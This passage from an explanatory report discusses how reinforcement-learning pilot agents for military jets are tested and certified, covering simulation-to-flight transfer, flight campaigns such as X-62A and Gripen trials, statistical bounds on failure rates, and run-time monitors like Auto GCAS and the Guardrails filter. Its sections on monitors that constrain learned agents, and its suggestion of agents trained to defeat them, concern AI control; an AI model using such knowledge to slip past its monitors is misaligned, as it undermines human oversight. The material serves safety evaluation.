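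*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review of certification methods which found that formal verification, run-time monitoring and limits built into the design each meet only some of the objectives. For a wingman, engineers could sensibly prove the few properties they can state exactly and measure the rest.

### When the agent makes its own data

Most of these steps depend on a fixed data set, which reinforcement learning does not have. The agent flies in a simulator, and its own choices determine what it sees next, so its experience changes as it improves. An agent that has learned to avoid stalls will rarely stall in later training, so it gets little practice at recovering from them and may lose what it learned earlier.

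In place of data requirements, reviewers can ask for the simulator's version, the reward formula, the starting conditions and the set of practice opponents. The developers can also log the situations the agent met, sort them into boxes and count how many fall in each, as EASA suggests for images. The log should show when each situation occurred, because even a million near-stalls in the first hour of training are weak evidence about the final agent. The counts also don't show whether the agent acted well in those situations.

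Civil guidance on reinforcement learning is only starting to appear. EASA (2026) added the topic to its concept paper in a draft published for comment in June. EUROCAE's page *WG-114*, about the European group working on the industry standard, lists June 2027 as the target for a study of the standard's gaps on reinforcement learning. Until then, a maker who says that a combat agent followed civil learning assurance should explain what replaced each step that assumes labelled data.

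### Whether explanations count as evidence

Engineers can investigate why a network gave a particular answer. A saliency map, for example, colours the parts of an image that most affected the output. Other methods fit a simple formula to the network's behaviour near one input, or show what kind of picture most strongly activates a given neuron. EASA wants makers to use such methods to look for bias and unintended behaviour, and to strengthen the link between inputs and outputs. Durand and colleagues consider them helpful for debugging but unnecessary for approval, which they think should rest on the performance of the whole system.

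Explanations are most valuable when they reveal a fault. If the saliency map for a runway detector highlights the shoreline, the developers have found a fault that a high score on coastal airfields would have hidden. A map that highlights the runway is much weaker evidence, because it concerns one image and may not reflect how the network works. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced networks' trained weights with random ones and found that some kinds of saliency map hardly changed. A reviewer could have found those maps convincing even though they revealed almost nothing about what the network had learned.

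Engineers can turn an explanation into better evidence by testing it. If they suspect that the detector relies on the shoreline, they can remove the shoreline from several hundred images, leave the runways unchanged and measure how many more runways it misses. To test whether an agent turned hard left because of the opponent's closing speed, they can rerun the encounter with only that speed changed and see whether the agent still turns.

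## Evidence from simulation and flight, and how much it proves

Engineers need a simulator to rerun an encounter with one speed changed, and the reliability of the results depends on how accurately the simulator models the physics. Whether an agent's turn succeeds depends on how fast the real jet rolls, how late its data arrive and what the other aircraft does next. Developers therefore test agents in increasingly realistic conditions, ending with flights in which a safety pilot can take over.

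### From a fast simulator to a real cockpit

An agent needs far more practice than real flights could provide, so training starts in a simplified simulator that runs much faster than real time. Lockheed Martin reports billions of simulated missions for its missile-evasion agents. The most promising agents then move to slower simulators with fuller models of the engine, aerodynamics and flight controls.

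*Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025), by a US Air Force test pilot, describes the remaining steps for agents that flew on the X-62A. In software-in-the-loop simulation, the agent's program controls a simulated aircraft on ordinary computers. In hardware-in-the-loop simulation, it runs on the equipment that will fly, which can expose faults such as commands that arrive late. The agent flies the jet only after both simulations. It moves the stick, rudder and throttle as a pilot would, and the F-16's own flight control system converts those inputs into movements of the control surfaces.

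Small aircraft can serve as a partial step between simulator and jet. Johns Hopkins APL's *AI-Piloted Aviation* mentions subscale aircraft that the laboratory built for the same programme. Small aircraft expose an agent to real wind and imperfect sensors, and a crash costs little. But Search warns that conclusions from small drones probably do not hold for fast jets, because the two move very differently.

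### Why varying the physics helps

Sim-to-real transfer is how far behaviour learned in simulation carries over to the real aircraft. Small errors in the simulation can make it fail. Suppose the simulated jet always responds to the stick after 0.10 seconds, so the agent learns to command the end of a roll 0.10 seconds early. If the real delay is 0.15 seconds and the jet rolls at 200 degrees per second, the agent will overshoot by 10 degrees every time.

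Engineers could try to measure the delay perfectly, but there are hundreds of such quantities, and some change with fuel, temperature and wear. The alternative is domain randomisation, in which the simulator draws new values for each practice mission from a chosen range. Ordinary training looks for the agent with the highest reward under one set of values. Randomised training looks for the agent with the highest average reward over the whole range. Here are invented scores for two agents:

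| Delay | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 seconds | 100 | 85 |
| 0.15 seconds | 40 | 80 |
| 0.20 seconds | 10 | 75 |
| Average | 50 | 80 |

Training with the delay fixed at 0.10 seconds would select agent A. Randomised training would select B, which is slightly worse at 0.10 seconds but twice as good if the real delay is 0.15. B may have learned manoeuvres that leave some margin for error. If it can use its recent observations, it may also have learned to estimate the delay from how the jet responds and adjust.

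The method works only if the ranges cover the real aircraft. A delay of 0.30 seconds would be outside the range B was trained on. Randomising the delay also doesn't prepare an agent for effects the simulator leaves out, such as the turbulence behind another jet. Because training rewards average performance, an agent can still do badly with some combinations of values within the ranges, so testers should examine the worst combinations separately.

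### What the flights set out to show

| Campaign | Aim | Target or threat | Flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Combat Evolution, 2022–23 | Test dogfighting agents safely | Simulated opponents, then a crewed F-16 | 21 |
| Have Remy, 2025 | Check that behaviour learned in simple simulators carries over | Simulated missiles | About 6 |
| Centaur on the Gripen E, 2025 | Fly an agent beyond visual range on a production fighter | A crewed Gripen D | 3 |
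| Have Heat, April 2026 | Let an agent act on live sensor data | A real T-38 jet | 8 |
| Rafale, 2026 | Not published | Not published | Not published |

Air Combat Evolution was a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It grew out of the AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020, which took place entirely in simulation. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes eight finalists, whose programs ranged from hand-written rules to fully learned agents. The finalists practised against each other, expert fighter pilots and simpler DARPA programs, some of which behaved like cruise missiles.

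DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that agents were installed on the X-62A in early December 2022. The programme manager, Ryan Hefron, told Airforce Technology that the first flights had no major problems but differed in some ways from the simulated results. In September 2023 an agent flew against a crewed F-16. According to DefenseScoop (2024), the team started with defensive manoeuvres, then moved to offensive ones, and finished with nose-to-nose encounters as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was the closing speed, the jets would have covered the distance between them in just over a second.

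Defense One (2024) reported that when Hefron was asked who won, he said the purpose was to establish a way of testing such agents safely. The teams also had rules for breaking off an engagement. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* mentions a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet, which let an agent make a dangerous descent without coming near the ground.

The flights achieved that purpose but are weak evidence about combat. The agent did not have to find its opponent. Search explains that the agent received the opponent's position and motion directly, as fewer than 100 numbers, whereas a real sensor can lose a target or report one that isn't there. Edwards Air Force Base also reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over the 21 flights, so the results come from more than one version.

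Have Remy was narrower in scope. In 2025, students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School and Lockheed engineers used simplified, randomised simulations to train agents to evade missiles. Aerospace America reports that Lockheed built dozens of agents and that the best moved up through three levels of simulator. At the highest level, the students sat in a cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they expected to see in flight. At least five agents then flew on the X-62A, in about half a dozen flights that autumn.

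The crew took off by hand, chose a scenario and an agent on a tablet, and handed over control. Each run ended when the agent dodged a simulated missile, the missile hit the jet, or the jet exceeded a safety limit. The participants did not publish how many runs ended each way, because they were testing whether the agents would fly the jet as they had flown the simulator. In some scenarios, no aircraft could have escaped. Lockheed's figure of "over 100 test points" is therefore not a count of missiles dodged.

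The participants agreed that the transfer had worked. Most of the manoeuvres were familiar, such as rolling upside down and pulling. But James Wang, a flight test engineer, recalled that to go left, one agent banked right and pushed instead of banking left and pulling. The push lifted the crew out of their seats. If the agent had done the same thing in the simulator, it transferred perfectly, and the pilots can discuss whether the tactic is any good. If it had not, the simulator was wrong about something. No published account settles whether it had.

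The Have Heat project moved from supplied data to a real sensor. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes agents that used live infrared data to intercept an airborne target in April 2026. It also describes a parallel project that tested enhanced safety rules, among other things. Lockheed Martin says Have Heat's objective was to show that the jet and its software could use real sensor data, and to validate the whole cycle from development to flight. The 27 intercepts show that the project met this objective, but they don't establish how often the agent succeeds.

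The Swedish flights used an ordinary Gripen E. Saab says such trials on the aircraft need neither an experimental jet nor a military test range (TWZ, *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements*, 2025). By the third flight, on 3 June 2025, Helsing's agent Centaur faced a crewed Gripen D. Centaur flew the manoeuvres and cued the pilot to fire (Felstead, *Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E with Helsing's Centaur AI*, 2025). An airborne radar aircraft gave both sides extra targeting data, which makes the runs without command data especially useful. Helsing trains Centaur by self-play, in which an agent practises against versions of itself. A human opponent therefore tests another kind of transfer, since people may use tactics that those versions never tried.

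Saab has since flown its own agents. Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* does not say how many flights there were. Even so, Saab expects the technology to enter operational testing or use within months, according to Shephard Media's *Saab's flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems*. The French tests are even harder to assess. Dassault Aviation (2026) announced that it had flown two new AI algorithms on the Rafale fighter. It called them mature enough for future upgrades but, according to CNA's *Dassault Aviation tests AI algorithms on Rafale fighter jet*, did not explain what they do or how it tested them, so an outsider cannot calculate anything from the announcement.

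The YFQ-42A crash is a reason for caution about these successes, although nobody has attributed it to a learned component. General Atomics reports that the aircraft was a total loss, and that technical authorities endorsed the corrected software after a joint review with the Air Force. The company gives the cause in one sentence and does not explain why earlier simulation and ground tests missed it. A simulator that takes its weight figures from the same source as the autopilot would hide such an error, because both would be wrong in the same way. Nothing published shows that this happened here, but reviewers of similar aircraft should ask whether the simulator and autopilot share a source for weight figures.

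*YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition from internal weapons* (Stassis, 2026) reported on 1 December that a YFQ-42A had fired an AIM-120 missile at a digital target. The test shows that the aircraft can launch the missile from its internal bay, but it could not show that the missile would hit a target, because there was no real target in the air.

### What a run of successes proves

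The arithmetic behind the 59 intercepts also works in reverse, to show what a given run of successes proves. If an agent fails on a fixed share of attempts, p, independently each time, testers look for the largest p that would still produce n successes in a row 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The 95% upper bound on the failure probability is 10.5% after 27 successes with no failures, and 3.0% after 100. For more than about 20 attempts, 3/n gives nearly the same answer, where n is the number of attempts.

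| Successes with no failure | The failure probability could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 27 | 10.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

As in the intercept requirement, the 95% describes how reliably the test would catch an agent that fails more often than the bound, not the chance that this agent fails less often.

The calculation also requires a count of all attempts, which is missing for Lockheed's 27 intercepts. If they had come from 40 attempts, the bound would be about 47%. A safety pilot's intervention has to count as well, because nobody knows what the agent would have done next. The team can exclude interventions made for unrelated reasons, such as a stray aircraft nearby, but only under rules written before the flight.

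For dangerous failures, the usual measure is a rate per flight hour, r. If failures occur independently at a constant rate, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−rT), and the same reasoning gives

T = 3.0 / r

To show a failure rate below one in a million hours, a programme needs about three million hours without a failure. The fleet of 200 jets from the earlier example, flying 60,000 hours a year, would take 50 years to fly that many. A single failure in that time would raise the requirement to 4.7 million hours, or 79 years. The same fleet would need five years to show that it met NATO's looser figure for drones, one loss in 100,000 hours.

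Flight-test campaigns fall far short of these numbers. If Have Heat's eight flights lasted an hour and a half each, they totalled 12 hours. Twelve hours without a dangerous failure show only that such failures happen less often than about once every four hours. The test had another purpose, and it cannot be used as evidence of safety in service.

A dangerous program can also build up a clean record. An autopilot that crashes on average once in 43 flights, roughly the YFQ-42A's record by June 2026, would have a 62% chance of completing 20 flights without a crash. If the error appears only with a certain load of fuel or weapons, the chance of a clean record depends on when testers first try that load.

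### Why test points count for less than they seem

All these figures assume independent attempts, and test points on the same flight are not independent. They share the weather, the software, the crew and often the starting conditions. Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size, the number of independent attempts that would be about as informative:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

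Here m is the number of test points per flight and ρ is the correlation between their results. If ρ is 0, results on the same flight are unrelated, and if ρ is 1, they all succeed or fail together. In Have Remy, 100 test points were spread over six flights. If the agent flew as predicted at every point, a ρ of 0.3 would make those 100 points equivalent to about 17 independent ones and raise the bound from 3% to 16%. A ρ of 1 would make them equivalent to six and raise the bound to 39%. Nobody has published the real correlation, so a careful reviewer would calculate the bound at both ends of the range.

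Have Remy also flew at least five agents. Evidence about one agent does not necessarily apply to another, even if the same engineers trained both in the same way. If each of five agents had flown 20 test points without a failure, the upper bound on each agent's failure rate would be 14%, even if all the points were independent. The 100 points together are better evidence about Lockheed's training method than about any agent that an air force might buy.

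Choosing the best agents in a simulator creates a further bias, because some will have scored well by exploiting an error in the simulated physics rather than by being good. More simulated runs will not identify these agents, because every run contains the same error. Flight-testing a few lower-scoring agents alongside the best ones would show whether the simulator ranks them correctly.

Nor are test points random samples of combat. Testers start with the easiest conditions, continue only if those go well, and avoid anything that might kill the crew. That is the right way to run a test and the wrong way to estimate a wartime failure rate. Suppose all 27 intercepts took place in clear air and succeeded, but 20% of wartime intercepts will take place in cloud, where an infrared sensor sees poorly. Without any evidence about cloud, the agent might fail there every time, and the overall bound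 becomes

0.8 × 10.5% + 0.2 × 100% ≈ 28%

More flights in clear air could never bring this below 20%. A few intercepts in cloud would help much more. Alternatively, the air force could limit the approval to clear air. Even the 20% is uncertain, because an enemy who learned of the weakness would seek out cloud.

### Checking the simulator against the aircraft

Simulated hours are easy to accumulate, which makes them an attractive substitute for flight hours. Peter Nilsson of Saab said that a one-hour simulated exercise on the company's new computers can generate data equivalent to a billion hours of human flying, according to Dagens PS's *Därför satsar Saab på AI i Gripen*. On paper, three such exercises without a failure would demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion per hour, the civil limit for a catastrophic failure condition, but only for the simulated aircraft.

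The real aircraft can fail in situations where the simulated one also fails, or in situations where the simulator wrongly predicts success. So

chance of failure in flight ≤ chance of failure in the simulator + chance that the simulator misses a failure

A billion simulated hours can bring the bound on the failure rate in simulation almost to zero, but only comparisons with real flights can measure how often the simulator misses a failure. A simulator that correctly predicted the results of 100 independent test points could still miss a failure on up to 3% of attempts. The total bound on the real failure rate is then 3%, the same as from 100 successful flights without a simulator.

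Engineers can learn more by comparing measurements from simulation and flight than by comparing pass/fail results. They can feed the recorded stick movements from a flight into the simulator and check whether the simulated jet follows the same path. They can then let the agent fly both the simulated and the real jet from the same starting point. A close match is harder to achieve in this second test, because the agent reacts to each small difference and may end up flying a different manoeuvre.

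Suppose many such comparisons show that the simulator's errors in predicting the closest distance between two aircraft average zero, with a standard deviation of 40 feet. In a new encounter, the simulator predicts that the agent will stay 200 feet outside its safety limit, a margin of five standard deviations. If the errors follow a bell curve, the agent will break the limit about once in 3.5 million such encounters. If engineers assume nothing about the shape of the errors, they can guarantee only that it will do so no more than once in 26. Nearly all the apparent safety comes from assuming a bell curve, and engineers cannot tell from a few dozen flights whether rare, large errors follow one.

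A prediction is stronger evidence if engineers record it before the flight, along with the error they will tolerate. Lockheed says it can recreate an agent's real behaviour in simulation after a flight. This is very useful for finding faults and preparing updates, but adjusting a simulator until it matches one flight does not show that it will predict the next. Lockheed also describes new algorithms that monitor how closely an agent's performance in the air matches its performance in simulation. Those measurements would be Have Remy's most direct evidence of transfer from simulation to flight, but the company has not released them.

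Agents also tend to fly outside the conditions in which a simulator is most accurate. Pilots seldom push a fighter into negative g, as Wang's agent did, so records of ordinary flying probably contain little data for modelling it. In the Air Force Research Laboratory's account of its X-62A work, an official calls it critical to fly agents to check how the simulator differs from live flight. The flights should include the strange manoeuvres, within safe limits, as well as the ones the pilots expected.

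### Other ways to need fewer flights

Earlier evidence can reduce the number of flights needed if it comes from a similar enough system. Suppose a previous version of an agent completed 100 intercepts without a failure, and the new version has completed 27. Counting all 127 gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 2.3%. If reviewers count each old intercept as half a new one, the bound is 3.8%, and if they ignore the old ones, it is 10.5%. The weight is a judgement, and it may have to be low. Trimble reports 9.3 million flight hours for General Atomics' standard autopilot, but they were little help with the YFQ-42A's autopilot, which was designed for hard turns.

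Reviewers can also take account of how carefully the makers developed and analysed the system. Suppose they are 90% sure, before any flight, that an agent has no dangerous fault within its operating domain, and believe that a faulty one would fail about once in 1,000 hours. After 1,000 hours without a failure, Bayes' rule puts the chance of a fault at

(0.1 × e⁻¹) / (0.9 + 0.1 × e⁻¹) ≈ 4%

The expected failure rate is then about one in 25,000 hours, whereas the flights alone would support only one in 330. If the reviewers had started out 50% sure that the network had no fault, the chance of a fault would be 27% and the expected rate about one in 3,700. The result depends heavily on the starting figure, which is difficult to defend for a network that nobody can fully inspect. It also depends on how often a fault is assumed to cause a failure, because a fault that appears once in 100,000 hours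 would almost certainly stay hidden for the first 1,000.

Simulation time is better spent searching for failures than waiting for them to occur at random. Suppose an agent may fail only when the sun is behind the target, the sensor drops out and the closing speed is very high. If each condition occurs in one encounter in 100, independently of the others, all three coincide once in a million encounters, and random testing would rarely find the problem. Engineers can instead impose all three conditions in every run. If the agent fails in 300 of 1,000 such runs, this combination contributes 0.3 failures per million encounters.

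The 300 failures are solid evidence of a weakness, at least in the simulator. The estimate of its frequency is much less reliable, because it assumes that the conditions are independent and that the engineers know how often each occurs. In combat the enemy chooses some of these conditions and could combine them, for example by attacking out of the sun while jamming the sensor. A search that finds no failures is reassuring only if it could have detected them, which reviewers can check by planting a known fault in a copy of the agent and asking the search team to find it.

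A fleet in service eventually accumulates the flight hours that a test programme cannot. Fifty aircraft that each fly 300 hours a year produce 15,000 hours annually, so one year without a failure is enough to show a failure rate below one in 5,000 hours. This assumes that all the aircraft run the same version, that units report every dangerous event, including those that ended harmlessly, and that the flying resembles the intended missions. Peacetime patrols, for example, would provide very little evidence about dogfights. The fleet must fly the first hours before this evidence exists, which is a good reason to fly them over empty ground or sea.

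Adding a safeguard may reduce testing the most, because it could replace the 30,000 clean attempts needed to show directly that at most one intercept in 10,000 is dangerous. Suppose that the agent gives a dangerous command on at most one intercept in 100, and that a separate monitor fails to stop at most one dangerous command in 100. Testers could demonstrate each limit at 95% confidence with 299 clean attempts. If the two fail independently, the combined limit is one dangerous intercept in 10,000. But if a shared cause, such as the wrong position report in Have Leash, defeats the monitor in even a tenth of the cases where the agent errs, the combined limit worsens to about one in 900.

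## Limiting the learned system in flight

Engineers can shift much of the burden of proof from the agent to a safeguard because the safeguard can be far simpler. In run-time assurance, which Have Leash would also use, they prove the correctness of the monitor that checks and corrects the agent's commands, and leave the agent largely unproven.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* why the monitor is easier to prove correct than the agent. The monitor has no mission to carry out, so the proof can ignore goals such as winning a fight or saving fuel. It also works the same way whatever produces the commands, so a more complicated agent doesn't make the proof harder, and engineers don't have to repeat it when they retrain the agent. Hobbs and colleagues add that a monitor should increase confidence in a system, but that the makers still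 need some confidence in the agent itself.

### When the monitor has to act

A monitor that waits for the aircraft to break a limit acts too late. Suppose a wingman must stay 500 feet from its leader, is closing at 100 feet per second, and can slow down by 10 feet per second every second. Before it stops closing, it will cover

100² / (2 × 10) = 500 feet

The monitor must make the wingman slow down while it is still 1,000 feet away, because at 900 feet braking alone can no longer prevent it from breaking a rule, even though it has not broken one yet.

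The safe set is the set of states from which an aircraft can keep obeying every limit. Engineers can sometimes calculate it before the flight, but for a fast jet, whose state includes position, speed, attitude and roll rate, the calculation is often impractical or gives a set so small that the monitor would interfere constantly. The alternative is to choose a backup manoeuvre and simulate it repeatedly during the flight, each time from the aircraft's current state. If the simulated aircraft stays within the limits and ends in a condition it can maintain, such as circling in clear airspace, the current state is safe. The simulation becomes less accurate the further ahead it has to predict.

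Monitors also differ in how they intervene:

| Type | What it does near a limit | When the agent regains full control | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | Replaces the agent's command with a backup manoeuvre | As soon as the aircraft is back in the safe set | Control may flip rapidly between the two |
| Latched | Starts a backup manoeuvre and holds it | When the aircraft meets a release condition, or a person resets the system | May keep the agent out for longer than necessary |
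| Filtering | Adjusts the agent's command as little as it can | Gradually, as the danger passes | Usually needs more computing |

Many filters use a control barrier function, h, which measures how far the aircraft is from a limit. The simplest rule is that h may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left:

rate of change of h ≥ −γ × h

If h is the height above a minimum altitude and γ is 0.1 per second, the aircraft may descend at up to 100 feet per second at 1,000 feet above the minimum, up to 20 feet per second at 200 feet above, and not at all at the minimum. Among the commands that satisfy the rule, the filter picks the one closest to the agent's.

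This is harder in a real aircraft because the stick does not set the rate of descent directly. Pulling it increases the g-force, which raises the nose and only then slows the descent. The aircraft may also be unable to pull as hard as the rule requires. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024) simulated a filter that kept an aircraft away from other traffic and inside a geofence, an invisible boundary in the air. They warn that simply capping the filter's commands at what the aircraft can do removes the mathematical guarantee.

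### Keeping fighters off the ground

The best-proven monitor in military aviation, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), protects human pilots. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 while turning at nearly 9 g over Arizona. The jet dropped from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds, while an instructor in another aircraft shouted at the student to recover. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled the jet up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

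Auto GCAS entered service on the F-16 in 2014 and on the F-35 in 2019. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), it relies on satellite navigation and a digital terrain map. It continuously predicts the path the jet would follow if a recovery began immediately. When that path, with a buffer added, meets the terrain, the F-16 version starts a single fixed manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull. The system is latched, so it holds the manoeuvre until the jet is clear of the ground.

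Lockheed Martin's count of those saved by the automatic ground collision avoidance system stood at 13 pilots and 12 aircraft in July 2026, according to The Aviationist. The company's *Autonomy Starts with Trust; Three Life-Saving Innovations We Rely on* (2019) had counted nine pilots and eight F-16s. These counts don't include crashes that the system failed to prevent. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these.

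The designers of Auto GCAS put doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. The system therefore does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or when equipment it depends on has failed. With a faulty navigation unit, it might roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground.

The designers also found a way to measure interference. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. Based on the results, the designers decided not to count a recovery as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. At the student's average rate of descent, more than 900 feet per second, an aircraft loses about 1,350 feet in that time. The Have Leash requirement on unnecessary activations still lacks such a definition.

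Auto GCAS is strong evidence that a monitor can work on a fighter, but avoiding the ground is a task unusually well suited to a monitor. The ground stays still, surveyors have mapped it, and pulling up is nearly always the right response. Avoiding another aircraft is harder because it moves and may turn the same way. Hobbs and colleagues describe an experimental system that chooses among nine manoeuvres to avoid mid-air collisions. Weber (2024) reports in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* that the Air Force Research Laboratory and its partners have combined this system with Auto GCAS.

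### A standard for monitors

Engineers who want approval for a monitored system can follow *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21), published in 2021 by the American standards body ASTM. The standard, written mainly for uncrewed aircraft, offers run-time assurance as an alternative to proving a complicated function during design. Its worked examples include a ground collision system and a machine-learning autopilot.

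The standard divides the safeguard into four parts. An input manager checks incoming data, a safety monitor detects misbehaviour, a recovery function provides backup control, and a switch selects which commands reach the aircraft. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues from the standard's working group, explains how rigorous these parts must be. If the learned function would otherwise have needed level A software, all four parts must meet level A but the network itself need not, so a network that could never meet the level A objectives could still be used.

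The makers must also show that the safeguard covers every condition in which the learned function will operate. In each condition, a monitor must be able to detect misbehaviour and a recovery function must be able to keep the aircraft safe. For example, if an agent is meant to fly between 5,000 and 40,000 feet but its backup manoeuvre needs 10,000 feet of height, the makers must either build another backup for low altitude or keep the agent above 10,000 feet. A reviewer can check this coverage without knowing anything about the network.

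The recovery function does not have to save the aircraft. In a cargo-drone project at the German Aerospace Center, the monitor ends the flight if the drone breaches its geofence, to keep it from reaching a populated area. Ending a flight this way is a sensible backup over empty fields but not over a town. The standard also lets a person act as the recovery function. In the autopilot example, the pilot is a second backup behind the automatic one.

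### Guardrails on a fighter

In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested a filter called Guardrails on the X-62A. They believe the test was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-sized fixed-wing aircraft. Singletary also runs a company that develops safety software for robots, so the results would be more convincing if an independent team reproduced them.

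Guardrails first defines a margin for each limit. For a minimum altitude of 18,700 feet, the margin is the jet's altitude minus 18,700. With several limits, it uses the smallest margin. The backup manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn in whichever direction is shorter. Guardrails simulates this turn from the jet's current state and sets h to the smallest margin along the way. This minimum also includes a check that the jet completes the turn. The safe set is all states where h is zero or more.

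Guardrails then blends the pilot's command with the backup's:

k = (1 − λ) × k_desired + λ × k_backup

λ = exp(−β × max(0, h))

Here k_desired is the pilot's command, k_backup is the backup's, and β sets how close to the limit the backup takes over. Far inside the safe set, λ is almost zero and the pilot has almost full control. At the edge, h is zero and λ is 1, so the jet follows only the backup's command. The guarantee follows because the safe set contains only states from which the backup can keep the jet within its limits.

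Suppose β is 0.01 per foot and h is 100 feet. Then λ = e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37. If the pilot pushes towards the floor by asking for 0.4 g while the backup asks for 1.5 g, the jet receives

0.63 × 0.4 + 0.37 × 1.5 ≈ 0.8 g

At 20 feet, λ is about 0.82 and the same two requests produce 1.3 g, so the nose starts to rise even though the pilot is still pushing. At 500 feet the backup would have had less than 1% of the influence.

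The size of the turn determines how early Guardrails must act at a geofence. A level turn has the radius

R = V² / (g × tan φ)

where V is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is the bank angle. At 200 metres per second (about 390 knots) and 60 degrees of bank, R is 200² / (9.81 × 1.73), or about 2.4 kilometres. A jet heading straight for the fence must start turning at least that far away, and earlier still to allow for the time it takes to roll. A steeper bank tightens the turn but increases the load on the pilot. In one test the jet banked to 75 degrees, which requires 3.9 g in a level turn, just under the limit of 4.

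Between 9 and 20 September 2024, the X-62A made five flights with Guardrails and completed 14 test points. A human pilot flew the jet and tried to break the limits.

| Limit | What the pilot tried | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard, asking for much more than 4 g | The command stayed within the limits, but the measured load briefly exceeded them by a fraction of a g |
| Floor of 18,700 feet and ceiling of 22,700 feet | Climbed into the ceiling, then pushed down into the floor | The jet stayed between them but bounced gently near the limits |
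| Geofence | Flew straight at it, then tried for about 25 seconds to roll into it | The jet turned and flew alongside the fence |
| Geofence, floor and g limits together | Attacked them repeatedly for ten minutes | The fence and floor held, with small g overshoots |

Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate, but they don't count g overshoots as failures, and the measured load exceeded its limit in at least three of the tests. Even 14 successes without an overshoot would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 19% at 95% confidence, or up to 45% if each flight counts as only one independent trial. The flights are better evidence that the method works on a real jet than of how often it fails.

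No AI agent flew in these tests. In principle the results should still apply to one, because the mathematics applies to commands from any source, and a pilot trying to break the limits is a demanding test. But an agent may send command sequences that no human would, and may stay at the edge of the safe set for much longer. Flights with an agent trained to defeat Guardrails would be a better test.

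### What the guarantee covers

The mathematical guarantee applies to the simplified aircraft model in Guardrails. The model represents the aircraft as a single point and leaves out angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. It also assumes that g-force follows each command smoothly without overshooting. The real jet's g-force did overshoot, because its control system is more complicated than the model. The error was small and harmless here, and Singletary and colleagues suggest either setting the commanded limit a little lower or modelling the controls in more detail.

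Other differences could matter more. The published equations leave out wind. If the jet in the example above turned away from the fence in a 30-metre-per-second wind (about 58 knots) blowing towards the fence, it would travel nearly 600 metres further towards the fence than the model predicts. Guardrails would detect the drift because it keeps recalculating from the jet's measured position, but that helps only if the jet can still turn harder. Guardrails also did not control speed, and the jet lost speed rapidly in some tests. Singletary and colleagues propose adding limits on pitch and angle of attack to prevent this.

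Makers therefore need separate evidence for at least three kinds of error:

- **Model error.** They can fly the backup manoeuvre at many speeds, weights and wind conditions and compare each path with the prediction.
- **Sensor error.** They can measure how wrong the reported position and altitude can be, including under jamming.
- **Delay.** They can measure the longest time between a sensor reading and the movement of the control surfaces.

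They can then turn the results into a buffer. A jet descending at 300 feet per second loses 60 feet during a delay of 0.2 seconds. If its altitude may also be wrong by 50 feet and its predicted path by another 90, the monitor's floor should be at least 200 feet above the real one. Hobbs and colleagues describe a more formal version, in which engineers add a range of possible disturbances to the model and prove that the aircraft stays safe for all of them. The guarantee holds only within that range, so a gust stronger than the engineers allowed for would invalidate it.

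### Safety trips and Have Holidays

The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reports that the X-62A's "safety trips", first proven in the late 1990s, check more than 200 limits. When the jet approaches one, a trip disconnects the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. The limits are narrower than what the jet can do, which leaves the pilot room to recover. In the Have Leash design by Hobbs and colleagues, the trips serve as the envelope monitor.

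The programme could change its software so quickly because of the trips. Calspan, which helps operate the jet, wrote in *VISTA In-Flight Simulator* (2005) that engineers could change the experimental system without extensive checks because flight safety did not depend on it. In 2022, an official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory made the same point about AI agents, which the team could update after a flight and fly again within hours.

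This speed depends on the safety pilot, who Calspan says is always on board during such tests. In an uncrewed fighter, the automatic fallback would have to take over in any attitude, at any speed and possibly with damaged sensors, and the makers would also have to prove that it could. The X-62A's record with its trips is therefore weak evidence that an uncrewed aircraft running the same agent would be safe.

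The Air Force tested newer rules in the Have Holidays project in April 2026. Kohler describes them as enhanced rules to stop autonomous aircraft from breaking limits set by their users. Engineers also installed an agent from an outside supplier, and DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports that they used it to evaluate the rules. If so, the project addressed the main gap in the Guardrails flights, although no published source connects the two. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) dates the announcement to 4 August.

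None of these accounts includes what the limits were, how often the agent approached them or whether the rules held. An agent that never came near a limit would have flown the same way with the rules switched off. To judge the test, a reviewer would need the number of interventions and the closest approach to each limit.

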